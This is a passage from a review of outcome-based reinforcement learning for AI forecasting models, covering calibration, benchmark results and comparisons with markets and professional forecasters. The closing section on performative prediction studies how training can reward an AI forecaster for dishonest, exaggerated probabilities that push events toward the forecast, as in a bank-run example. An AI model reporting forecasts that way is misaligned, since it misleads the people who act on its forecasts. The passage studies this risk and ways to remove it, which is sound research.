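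The second experiment used real laboratory results and a 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-4B. Biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes in the cell changed. The model estimated the chance that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity, described in the question by 15 marker genes. Half the training examples showed a strong effect. The test used genes whose suppression the model had not been trained on.

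| Task and algorithm | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Artificial data, without it | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments, with the division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments, without it | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it only measures here whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the failure. The AUC fell because forecasts for 60% events and 95% events were pushed to the same extreme.

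Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score, but they also calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias. Ye and colleagues have since tested both scores by training a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on questions that often have more than two possible answers.

For such questions, Ye and colleagues derive a general formula. Let *q*ₖ be the true probability of outcome *k*, let *σ*ₖ be the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if *k* happens, and let *ε* be the small constant that prevents division by zero. In large groups, the division replaces *q*ₖ with the target

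*q̃*ₖ = [*q*ₖ/(*σ*ₖ + *ε*)] / Σⱼ [*q*ⱼ/(*σ*ⱼ + *ε*)],

where the sum covers all the outcomes. The target is correct only if every outcome has the same *σ*. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the targets become 67%, 20% and 13%, which is overconfident. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets become 33%, 40% and 27%, and the wrong candidate leads.

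In Ye and colleagues' runs, the division made the model overconfident. They measured forecasts with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors across a question's options and so runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 on questions with several options. The model scored 0.731 before training. After training on the log score, it scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Training on the Brier score gave 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but part of that gap came from unusable answers, which made up 121 of the 3,188 from the model trained with the division. Among usable answers alone, the model trained with the division still scored significantly worse, though accuracy did not differ significantly.

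### Extreme forecasts and gibberish

Turtel and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model in their Polymarket study. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. The model's reasoning described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000. Its output on another question included the sentence "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although a probability of 1 allows no chance that something was missed.

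Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model began to switch between English and Chinese while reasoning and to leave sentences unfinished. The researchers attribute this to large, noisy datasets and to rewards that fail to distinguish valid forecasts from invalid ones. GRPO probably contributes too, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If garbled reasoning ends in a forecast of 5% and the answer is No, the update reinforces the garbled text along with the forecast. The reward does not discourage garbled reasoning as long as it leads to forecasts about as good as those from clear reasoning.

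Turtel and colleagues added several safeguards:

- An automatic scorer deducts reward for nonsense, for out-of-place passages in other languages and for answers without an explanation.
- An answer with no readable probability gets the worst possible Brier score.
- Limits on length and a rule for stopping early prevent long runs from collapsing.

They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of the group's mean. Its final model was about as accurate as the one trained using GRPO without the division.

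When the researchers trained with the safeguards on their larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and the model produced less gibberish, though some broken phrases remained. This run changed both the data and the safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. A lower share of extreme forecasts also isn't always better. The test questions included whether London's highest temperature on a given day would fall within a range of about one degree Fahrenheit, and a good forecast for a question like that can be well below 10%.

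The scorer can also add a bonus for the quality of an explanation. This bonus depends on how convincing the reasoning looks rather than on what happened, so it partly brings back the judge that outcome labels were meant to replace. Ye and colleagues penalize the student only when its probabilities are unreadable or don't add up to about 1, or when it calls tools that don't exist. These penalties don't change the best forecasting strategy as long as that strategy can satisfy the checks.

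Software can cause instability too. In a guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic explains that developers often use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the weights. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which biases the updates. Mantic corrected for the difference by reweighting the advantages.

### Repeated questions

Turtel and colleagues showed their model each Polymarket question only once. They say that further passes cause severe overfitting, but they publish no comparison. *Future-as-Label* also appears to have used a single pass, since 160 training steps of 32 questions each make 5,120, exactly the number of questions in its training set.

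Bereket and Leskovec trained their gene model for 16 passes over a similarly sized dataset of about 6,000 examples. Without the division, the version that did best on validation data came from the 15th pass, and it was well calibrated on new genes. Repetition is therefore not always harmful, even when the labels are noisy. It may do more harm with news questions, because one remembered result can reveal the answers to many related questions, whereas results for one gene may reveal less about another. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of data.

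Ye and colleagues' settings fall in between. A full run of 120 steps, each with 128 combinations of event and date, covers their 3,965 combinations almost four times, though they may have kept a version from earlier in the run. They also trained a second model on the same 1,028 outcomes, but with only one date per event. At any given step, the second model had seen each of its questions about four times as often as the first had, and its final Brier score was worse, at 0.668 against 0.626. The first model had to forecast each outcome from different sets of news, which seems to be a better use of an outcome than repeating the same question. Its advantage was largest for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event was due to close.

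### Rollouts or questions

With a fixed budget, a developer can sample many rollouts on a few questions or a few rollouts on many. For noisy outcomes, the second choice looks better. With 512 rollouts, 128 questions with four rollouts each cover four times as many outcomes as 32 questions with 16 each, which halves the noise that comes from the outcomes. The studies made quite different choices:

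| Training run | Rollouts per question | Questions per batch | Questions per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Mantic | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Ye and colleagues, without memory | 16 | 128 | 64 |
| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiments | 4 | 512 | 64 |

Mantic found that batches larger than 64 tended to destabilise training, which is surprising because a larger batch averages over more outcomes. The two runs with larger batches split each batch into several updates of 64 questions, so they may contradict this finding less than they seem to. But when Ye and colleagues reproduced OpenForecaster's training, they used 1,024 questions per update and reported no instability. None of these studies published a comparison of batch sizes, so 64 is a common choice rather than an established limit.

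Small groups work better with a proper score than with right-or-wrong rewards. If every rollout in a group solves a math problem correctly, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that group. Mantic notes that two forecasts almost always differ at least slightly, so nearly every group has different scores to compare.

### Other ways to learn from outcomes

Halawi and colleagues train a model to reproduce forecasts that did well. This method is simple and needs no reinforcement learning, and the model imitates only text that someone has already selected. But selecting by outcome introduces a bias. Suppose a developer keeps the best of the four forecasts in the earlier example, which is 0.8 after every Yes and 0.5 after every No. If the true probability is 70%, the model learns to answer 0.8 in 70% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, and never the correct 0.7. If the original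 forecasts ranged from 0 to 1, it would learn to answer 0 or 1. This helps explain why Halawi and colleagues had to discard forecasts far from the crowd's.

Preference training, which Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger used, has a similar weakness. The model learns which of two forecasts was closer to the outcome but not by how much. For an event with a 70% chance, the higher forecast is closer 70% of the time, whether the pair is 0.7 and 0.8 or 0.7 and 0.99. Like GRPO's division, this discards the size of the occasional large loss. The method does penalise departures from the original model, which limits how extreme the forecasts can become. Turtel and colleagues included preference training as a baseline in their Polymarket study, and ReMax was the most accurate of the methods they trained on the same 10,000 questions.

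A third option is to leave the student unchanged and train a separate program to correct its probabilities. Xu and colleagues report that one such calibrator outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting. They recommend comparing the two with the same data, model and computation, because otherwise researchers may credit reinforcement learning with a correction that a much simpler tool could make.

All of these methods can use events that have already resolved. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, instead train on events that are still open. Their system collects about 2,000 possible questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. The daily cycle runs as follows:

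1. At 20:00, the system issues questions that should resolve the next day. The student must search the web at least once, and the system stores four rollouts per question without a reward.
2. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and adds the Brier reward to each stored rollout.
3. GRPO updates the weights with the completed rollouts. It trains only on text the student wrote, not on the pages its searches returned.

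The student can search without an archive or filter because the outcomes have not happened yet. Han and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days on two graphics processors, and the models' calibration improved over that time.

Every event has to resolve within about a day, so the student is not trained to forecast months ahead. Over five days, the system discarded 36% of the questions because it could not find an outcome at the scheduled time. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some results came out late. Discarding questions after the event can bias the labels. The student can also look up betting odds.

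### Does the reward teach rationalisation?

Xu and colleagues are concerned that rewarding a single realised outcome can teach a student to write reasoning that explains the outcome instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand. A single update does push the student this way, because after a Yes it reinforces whatever arguments led to a forecast of 0.8, including bad ones. But the student never sees the outcome while it is reasoning, and similar evidence on other questions will sometimes precede a No. Over enough different questions, training reinforces an argument on balance only if it helps the student predict. The concern is more serious when the student sees the same questions repeatedly, or when there are too few similar questions for luck to average out.

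Xu and colleagues cite work by Singh, Reddy and Chopra that addresses this by grouping similar situations and rewarding forecasts against how often the event happened in the group. If 14 of 20 similar questions resolved Yes, the target is 70% for each, so no single update pulls the forecast towards 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues describe combining this method with limits on which parts of the output the reward can change as safer than rewarding single outcomes. However, 20 questions give only a rough estimate, and the target is wrong if the situations are less alike than they appear.

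There is some evidence that outcome training teaches more than rationalisation. Ye and colleagues had other models forecast from the articles their model found before and after training. The Brier scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 0.011 and 0.012 respectively when they used the articles found after training. Training had therefore taught the model to find more informative evidence, which learning to invent explanations would not do.

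The student also became better at using evidence. When it and the untrained model read the same articles, the student's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Without articles, it was still 0.035 better, so more than half of the improvement may come from general habits, such as avoiding extreme forecasts, and the rest from using the articles better.

Neither result shows that the written reasoning produces the forecast. Xu and colleagues describe a study by Sarfati and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of open-weight models and found that many forecasts were largely settled before the models wrote any reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their gene model's calibrated probabilities do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. Because the reward depends only on the final number, training can improve a model's forecasts without making its explanations more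 faithful.

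## How much outcome training improves forecasts

In each of the main studies, training on outcomes improved the model's forecasts on questions it had not trained on. The table shows scores before and after training, next to the score of a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions.

| Study | Student | Test | Uninformed forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
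| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| The same | Qwen3-32B | 500 generated questions | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Mantic, for Thinking Machines | GPT-OSS-120B | Metaculus questions, second quarter of 2025 | 22.3 points | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |
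| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 797 forecasts of 230 Forecast-Dojo events | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| The same | GLM-4.5-Air | 343 questions from the FutureX benchmark | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

These scores use four different scales. The two studies by Turtel and colleagues use the ordinary Brier score. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors across all of a question's options, which doubles the Brier score on a yes/no question. Mantic's points are a log score, rescaled so that always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. OpenForecaster uses a Brier-type score for free-text answers, where higher is better.

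Even scores on the same scale are comparable only if the questions are the same. The student that scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions is not necessarily a better forecaster than the one that scored 0.190 on Polymarket questions.

The 0.190 score also comes from combining seven forecasts per question. The best student model trained on 10,000 questions scored 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining forecasts improved this to 0.190, but the study doesn't separate the two effects. OpenAI's o1, probably a much larger model, scored 0.202. The 0.190 score is significantly better than o1's at the 5% level, but a second trained version's score of 0.192 is not.

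### Comparison with constant forecasts

*Future-as-Label* reported the largest improvement in Brier score among the yes/no studies, 27% on its Metaculus questions, but its student had almost no skill before training. The untrained student had a Brier score of 0.247 and a log score of −0.721. Always answering 50% gives 0.25 and −0.693, which is slightly worse on the Brier score but better on the log score.

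Beating 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%, is weak evidence of foresight, because a forecaster who knows only what share *f* of the questions will resolve Yes can always answer *f* and score *f*(1 − *f*). That would match the trained student's 0.179 on the Metaculus questions if 23% of them resolved Yes, and its 0.198 on the generated questions if 27% did. Such shares are common. In the data for the five-rule comparison, which Turtel and colleagues built by the same procedure, 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes. If the share was the same for the generated questions here, always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204 on them, only slightly worse than the trained student.

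Mantic used a harder baseline: always answering 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that had resolved Yes in the previous quarter's tournament. This would have earned 22.3 points on the test. The untrained model scored 16.3 points more than this and the trained model 23.5 more, so training increased the lead over the baseline by 44%. On average (geometric mean), the constant forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 58%, the untrained model 65% and the trained model 69%.

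This result is in some doubt because the test period in Mantic's study falls within the training period. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The student therefore trained on outcomes from after the events it had to forecast, and some of those outcomes may have revealed how the events turned out.

Ye and colleagues trained their model, AlphaBet, to search for its own evidence. It also started close to the uninformed forecast, which gives every option the same probability. On Forecast-Dojo, its Brier score was 0.040 better than the uninformed forecast's before training and 0.145 better after. Its log score before training was not measurably better than the uninformed forecast's.

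Afifi and colleagues report that their trained student scored 0.254 on 265 Polymarket questions (lower is better), ahead of four commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, but a difference of 0.002 over 265 questions is too small to rank two models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten every model in the comparison. So would never answering, because the scoring counts a missing answer as 0.25. The questions were difficult, because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Still, the market price itself scored 0.189, so a much better forecast was possible.

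The student's margin over Claude Opus 4.5 grew to 0.007 on the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%. Afifi and colleagues conclude that training helps most where the crowd is undecided. However, the student scored 0.274 on these questions, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time, and by a wider margin than on the full set.

### Comparison with market prices

None of the trained students matched the market. On the 1,265 Polymarket questions, the market price on the prediction date had a Brier score of 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original student and the market. On Forecast-Dojo, the crowd typically assigned the actual outcome about twice the probability that the untrained model did and about 1.5 times the probability that AlphaBet did.

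A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Turtel and colleagues tested this with simulated bets. For each question, they bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the trained model's forecast, paying the market price plus one cent for costs. These bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12%. Bets based on o1's forecasts made a profit of $39.

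If the prices were right and the outcomes independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, and the extra cents would lead to an expected loss of about $13. A $52 profit is hard to explain by luck alone, but the $13 difference between the student's profit and o1's could easily be chance. The untrained model also made a profit, so the bets do not show that finding errors in prices requires outcome training.

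Nearly all of the trained student's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. Its bets on these won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions priced far from 50%, the student did no better than chance. A price near 50% can mean that informed traders disagree, or that few people have traded yet. The simulation excluded only questions with no trading, so it could include thinly traded markets, where a real buyer might have had to pay well over one cent above the last price.

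Afifi and colleagues withheld the market price from their student model because seeing the price hides differences in skill. When models could look up the price, their Brier scores all fell between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Removing the price worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured. Giving the price to only one of two forecasters can therefore reverse which one scores better.

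### Calibration and ranking

Some of these improvements could have come from correcting the original model's answers with a table that converts each stated probability to the frequency with which such forecasts came true. A perfect table would remove the reliability term of the Brier score. That term is at least the square of the expected calibration error (ECE), because an average of squared gaps is never below the square of the average gap. The Qwen3-32B student in *Future-as-Label* had an ECE of 0.2175 on the Metaculus questions before training, so its reliability term was at least 0.047. Removing that term would have improved the Brier score from 0.247 to about 0.200 or lower without changing the weights. Training improved it to 0.179.

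| Test | Improvement from training | Available from a conversion table |
|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.068 | at least 0.047 |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated questions | 0.045 | at least 0.030 |
| Polymarket study | 0.025 | at least 0.008 |

These estimates are rough, because a table fitted to the test questions looks better than one a developer could build beforehand, especially with only 293 questions. But they suggest that at least two thirds of the gain in *Future-as-Label* could have come from correcting the original model's stated confidence. The Polymarket student was better calibrated from the start, with an ECE of 0.089, so the same correction would have helped it less.

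A conversion table can't improve the ranking of events. In the five-rule comparison, researchers measured ranking directly and found that training improved it only slightly. AlphaBet's results are better evidence that training can improve ranking. The option it rated most likely was correct in 50.5% of its Forecast-Dojo forecasts, up from 41.6%, and its accuracy on FutureX rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. Correcting overconfidence without reordering each question's options could not have produced these gains.

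OpenForecaster's accuracy also improved, rising from 19.3% to 22.4% on the validation set in the experiment that used 20,000 free-text questions from *Forbes* articles. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model with no previous reinforcement learning, improved the most, and its accuracy on the test questions rose by 25 percentage points. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* attributes this partly to the model's poor initial performance. Some of the gain may also come from reasoning practice that newer models have already had.

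The same project also shows that a model's accuracy and calibration do not fully determine its Brier-type score. One variant first learned to imitate 10,000 forecasts written by another model, Grok-3-Mini, and then trained on outcomes. It was more accurate than the standard version and almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier-type score was slightly worse, presumably because its confidence differed less between right and wrong answers.

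Afifi and colleagues' student model improved mainly in calibration, with its expected calibration error falling from 0.185 to 0.128. It also gave a forecast for nearly every question, compared with 79% before training. Answering more questions makes the model more useful, but it improves the score only if the additional forecasts score better than the 0.25 assigned to unanswered questions.

### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

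Ye and colleagues prove that a searching student's error splits into an information gap (evidence it failed to find) and a reporting gap (a wrong probability for the evidence it has). Nobody can measure either gap directly on real events, because that would require knowing the ideal forecast, so they measured how much training changed each one.

The researchers saved the articles that the original model and AlphaBet had each found for every test question, then gave both sets to several models, which forecast from the articles without tools. Comparing two models' forecasts from the same articles isolates the effect of judgment, and comparing one model's forecasts from the two sets isolates the effect of search. The table gives Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2, where assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes scores 0.771.

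| Reader | No articles | Articles found by the original model | Articles found by AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (original model) | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The original model scored 0.702 when reading the articles it had found, and AlphaBet scored 0.628 when reading its own. About 0.059 of this 0.074 improvement came from changing which model read the articles, and 0.015 came from changing which model found them. So better judgment accounted for roughly four fifths of the gain, and better searching for one fifth.

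Without articles, the original model did worse than assigning equal probabilities, and AlphaBet did only marginally better, so even after training the model could barely predict these events from memory. Having articles improved every reader's score by about 0.10 to 0.12, much more than switching from the original model's articles to AlphaBet's did. GPT-5.6 Terra made better use of AlphaBet's articles than AlphaBet did, so training had not closed the reporting gap.

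When the models searched for themselves, the improvement was larger, from 0.731 to 0.626. Nearly all of the additional improvement arose because the original model forecast worse during its own search than when it later received the same articles in one batch. AlphaBet did equally well both ways. It may have learned to keep track of evidence over a long series of searches, although the two conditions also used different prompts.

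In Mantic's experiment, research agents gathered information on each question before training and summarised it in a fixed prompt. With this research and tools for describing when an event might happen, training added 7 points. Without either, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model had with both. The research and tools therefore raised the score more than training alone did, and they also made training more effective. The experiment removed both at once, so the contribution of each is unknown.

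Levy found a similar limit with student models that read a few paragraphs of summarised news. Their forecasts improved with more training and with stronger starting models, then plateaued at a level that depended on how much information the summaries contained. We would expect this from the two gaps, because training on fixed summaries can reduce only the reporting gap. If a summary omits the decisive fact, even a model that reads it perfectly will make a worse forecast than someone who found that fact.

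Training on fixed text may even make a model search less. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which gives the model passages instead of having it search for them. When they let the trained model search, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original. Its score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX. The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage because it was designed for a system that supplies the evidence.

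### Transfer to other questions

Training OpenForecaster on news also improved its calibration on three benchmarks outside news, which it answered without retrieved text. These were SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (very difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects). Better calibration could reduce false statements in practice. For example, a developer could substitute "I do not know" for any answer whose stated confidence is below 10%.

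This transfer may have little to do with predicting future events. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward for ordinary question answering, and this also improved calibration on other datasets. Both projects trained a model to give a short answer and a well-calibrated confidence, which is also what factual benchmarks test. To find out what real-world outcomes add, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of training on the same model.

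A second test used questions about events as late as 2028. Most have no outcome yet, so the researchers checked whether the model's forecasts contradicted each other. If the model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both forecasts. One measure estimates the size of this guaranteed profit, and another compares the contradictions with what random noise would produce.

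*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports improvements of 44% and 19% on these two measures of consistency in its main text, but 15% and 4% in the detailed results in its appendix. Contradictions between the probability of two events both happening and the probability of each one fell by 75% on the first measure. But on the simplest check, which compares the probability of an event with that of its opposite, contradictions rose by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second. The overall improvement is therefore small and uneven, and consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate.

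There is better evidence for some transfer between kinds of forecasting question. The student model in *Future-as-Label* trained on generated questions and improved on human-written ones. OpenForecaster trained on data that included 2,000 Metaculus questions. On 449 later Metaculus questions, it did better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. On OpenForecaster's own test set, accuracy fell gradually from May to August 2025, as the events got later relative to the training data, but the trained models remained more accurate than the original versions throughout.

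Han and colleagues used live events to test whether training carries over to new questions. After eight days of training on yes/no questions in FutureWorld, their three small models improved in accuracy and Brier score on the same 500 questions. The researchers then gave the models new questions on five consecutive days, including multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options and questions with numerical answers. All three did better than before training, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

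However, the students in FutureWorld could read prediction markets and betting sites. They may have partly learned to find and repeat the current odds, which would work in any format for which odds exist. Han and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and leave studying its effect to future work.

### AI forecasters against people in 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

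When Wilson ranked individual bots and professionals together, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The near-tie applies only to the best bots, as a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, gives the standings on 20 August, when the contest was still under way. A bot called laertes was first, people were second and third, and the bots of Cassi AI and Mantic were fourth and fifth. AI systems held five of the top ten places. Preseen had come third in the spring contest.

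ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it warns that these estimates become less reliable over time.

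The platform questions also come with the market's price, and a system can do well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the scores of ForecastBench's entrants with those of the prices they were given. As of 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance would explain among 527 forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore doesn't mean forecasting better than the market.

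### What the leading systems rely on

Most leading AI forecasters whose methods are public combine strong general models with elaborate research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's description of the system doesn't mention outcome training. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers in its fall 2025 tournament and concluded that the design of these programs matters much more when everyone uses leading models.

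Mantic is the clearest case of a successful competitor that has also published work on outcome training. But it did not use fine-tuning for its results up to fall 2025, when it beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast. It described its trained model in March 2026, in time for the summer contests, but that description gives results only on past questions. Mantic also searched for the best mixture of five forecasts from different models, which turned out to be two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model helped partly because its errors differed from the other models' errors. Outcome training could therefore contribute to a leading system even if the trained model alone is no better than its rivals.

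Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, combines commercial models with models it has trained itself. It has not said whether it trains its own models on outcomes. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, promotes a small forecasting model that runs on a single graphics processor. In July it compared the model's performance with that of superforecasters, but it was assessing its own product, and the model did not yet have any ForecastBench results. The large AI companies may also train their general models on outcomes without announcing it.

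A tournament result cannot separate the effects of the model, the research and the training. Ye and colleagues' experiments come closer, because every model used the same articles and similar tools. Outcome training lowered GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626, producing the model called AlphaBet. BLF, an improved research procedure that leaves the weights unchanged, lowered the score to 0.671, more than half of the improvement from training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model that Ye and colleagues did not train, scored 0.624, so outcome training helped GLM-4.5-Air about as much as switching to a better general model would have. The models trained in these studies all started well behind the best models of their time, so it is uncertain how much the same training would improve a model that already forecasts as well as professional forecasters.

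## When predictions or decisions change the outcomes

Now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as professionals, people have more reason to act on their forecasts, and acting on a forecast can change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

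Training on resolved events satisfies this assumption. If a student answers a question about a ceasefire deadline that has already passed, nothing it writes can change the outcome, so no rollout can score better by influencing events. Training on open events, as FutureWorld does, is just as safe if nobody sees the forecasts before the events resolve. The assumption can fail when a developer publishes forecasts, or customers act on them, and the developer then trains the student on the outcomes.

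*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a crime forecast brings police who deter the crime.

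### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

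A forecast of *p* is accurate if the true chance after publication is also *p*. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this condition, so an honest forecaster could publish any of the three.

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

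Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% tie for the best Brier score, although the bank probably survives after the first and fails after the second. Announcing that a run is certain scores even better, although that forecast is false and makes a run more likely than any other forecast would. The log score rules out 100% because the penalty would be unlimited if no run occurred, but the best-scoring forecast is still about 97%, which produces a true chance of about 94%.

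A weaker influence also distorts the incentive. Suppose each 10 points added to a forecast raise the chance of the event by 2 points, and 80% is the only accurate forecast. Reporting 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.160, where lower is better. Reporting 90% raises the true chance to 82% and lowers the expected score to 0.154. The exaggeration worsens the score, but making the event easier to predict improves it by more. Under the Brier score, the best report differs from the true chance by the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%, unless the best report is 0% or 100%. In this example the best report is 90%, so it is wrong by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points.

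Oesterheld and colleagues prove that forecasters normally have an incentive to report dishonestly when their forecasts affect outcomes. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast does not score best. If outcome probabilities depend smoothly on the forecast, and that relationship is drawn at random, a best-scoring forecast is almost never honest when it gives every outcome some probability.

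For yes/no questions, a scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as the developer wants if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, but such a rule needs very uneven penalties. With an influence of 0.2, an exponential rule that keeps the error within one percentage point penalises the same small mistake about 28 times as heavily at 67% as at 50%. A model trained on it might hardly learn to forecast probabilities where mistakes are penalised lightly. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

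### Training for honest forecasts

Another remedy is to compare forecasts while holding the outcome's probability fixed, so that the best forecast is the one that matches that probability. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes it brings about. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if predictions influence outcomes weakly enough and the loss function meets certain conditions.

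In the bank example, suppose the newspaper repeatedly retrains its AI to match the frequency of runs that followed its previous forecasts. Its forecasts fall to 10% if they start at 50%, but rise to 90% if they start at 70%. Either way, the final forecast matches the frequency of runs, but the bank's chance of failing depends on an arbitrary starting point.

A stable model can also predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that stable models can have very high losses on the outcomes they cause, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated on those outcomes and still have the highest possible loss. For example, the 60% bank forecast is calibrated but scores much worse than the other two calibrated forecasts.

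Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the training algorithm matters too. An algorithm that treats the outcome as fixed when it computes the update leads towards honest forecasts. Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, can instead reward the model for influencing the outcome. With GRPO, this largely depends on whether the rollouts in a group share an outcome. The table uses the earlier event, for which the honest forecast is 80%.

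| What the developer does | Expected Brier score of 80% | Expected Brier score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes 80% and scores both on that outcome | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Publishes 90% and scores both on that outcome | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| Publishes each forecast in a separate, similar case | 0.160 | 0.154 |

When two forecasts are scored against the same outcome, the honest one scores better whichever one the developer publishes, because any influence on the outcome affects both scores. The exaggerated forecast scores better if each has its own outcome, as happens when an agent acts separately in each rollout. The incentive to exaggerate can also return if a developer trains several versions of a student and keeps the one with the best live score, because this favours versions whose forecasts shape events.

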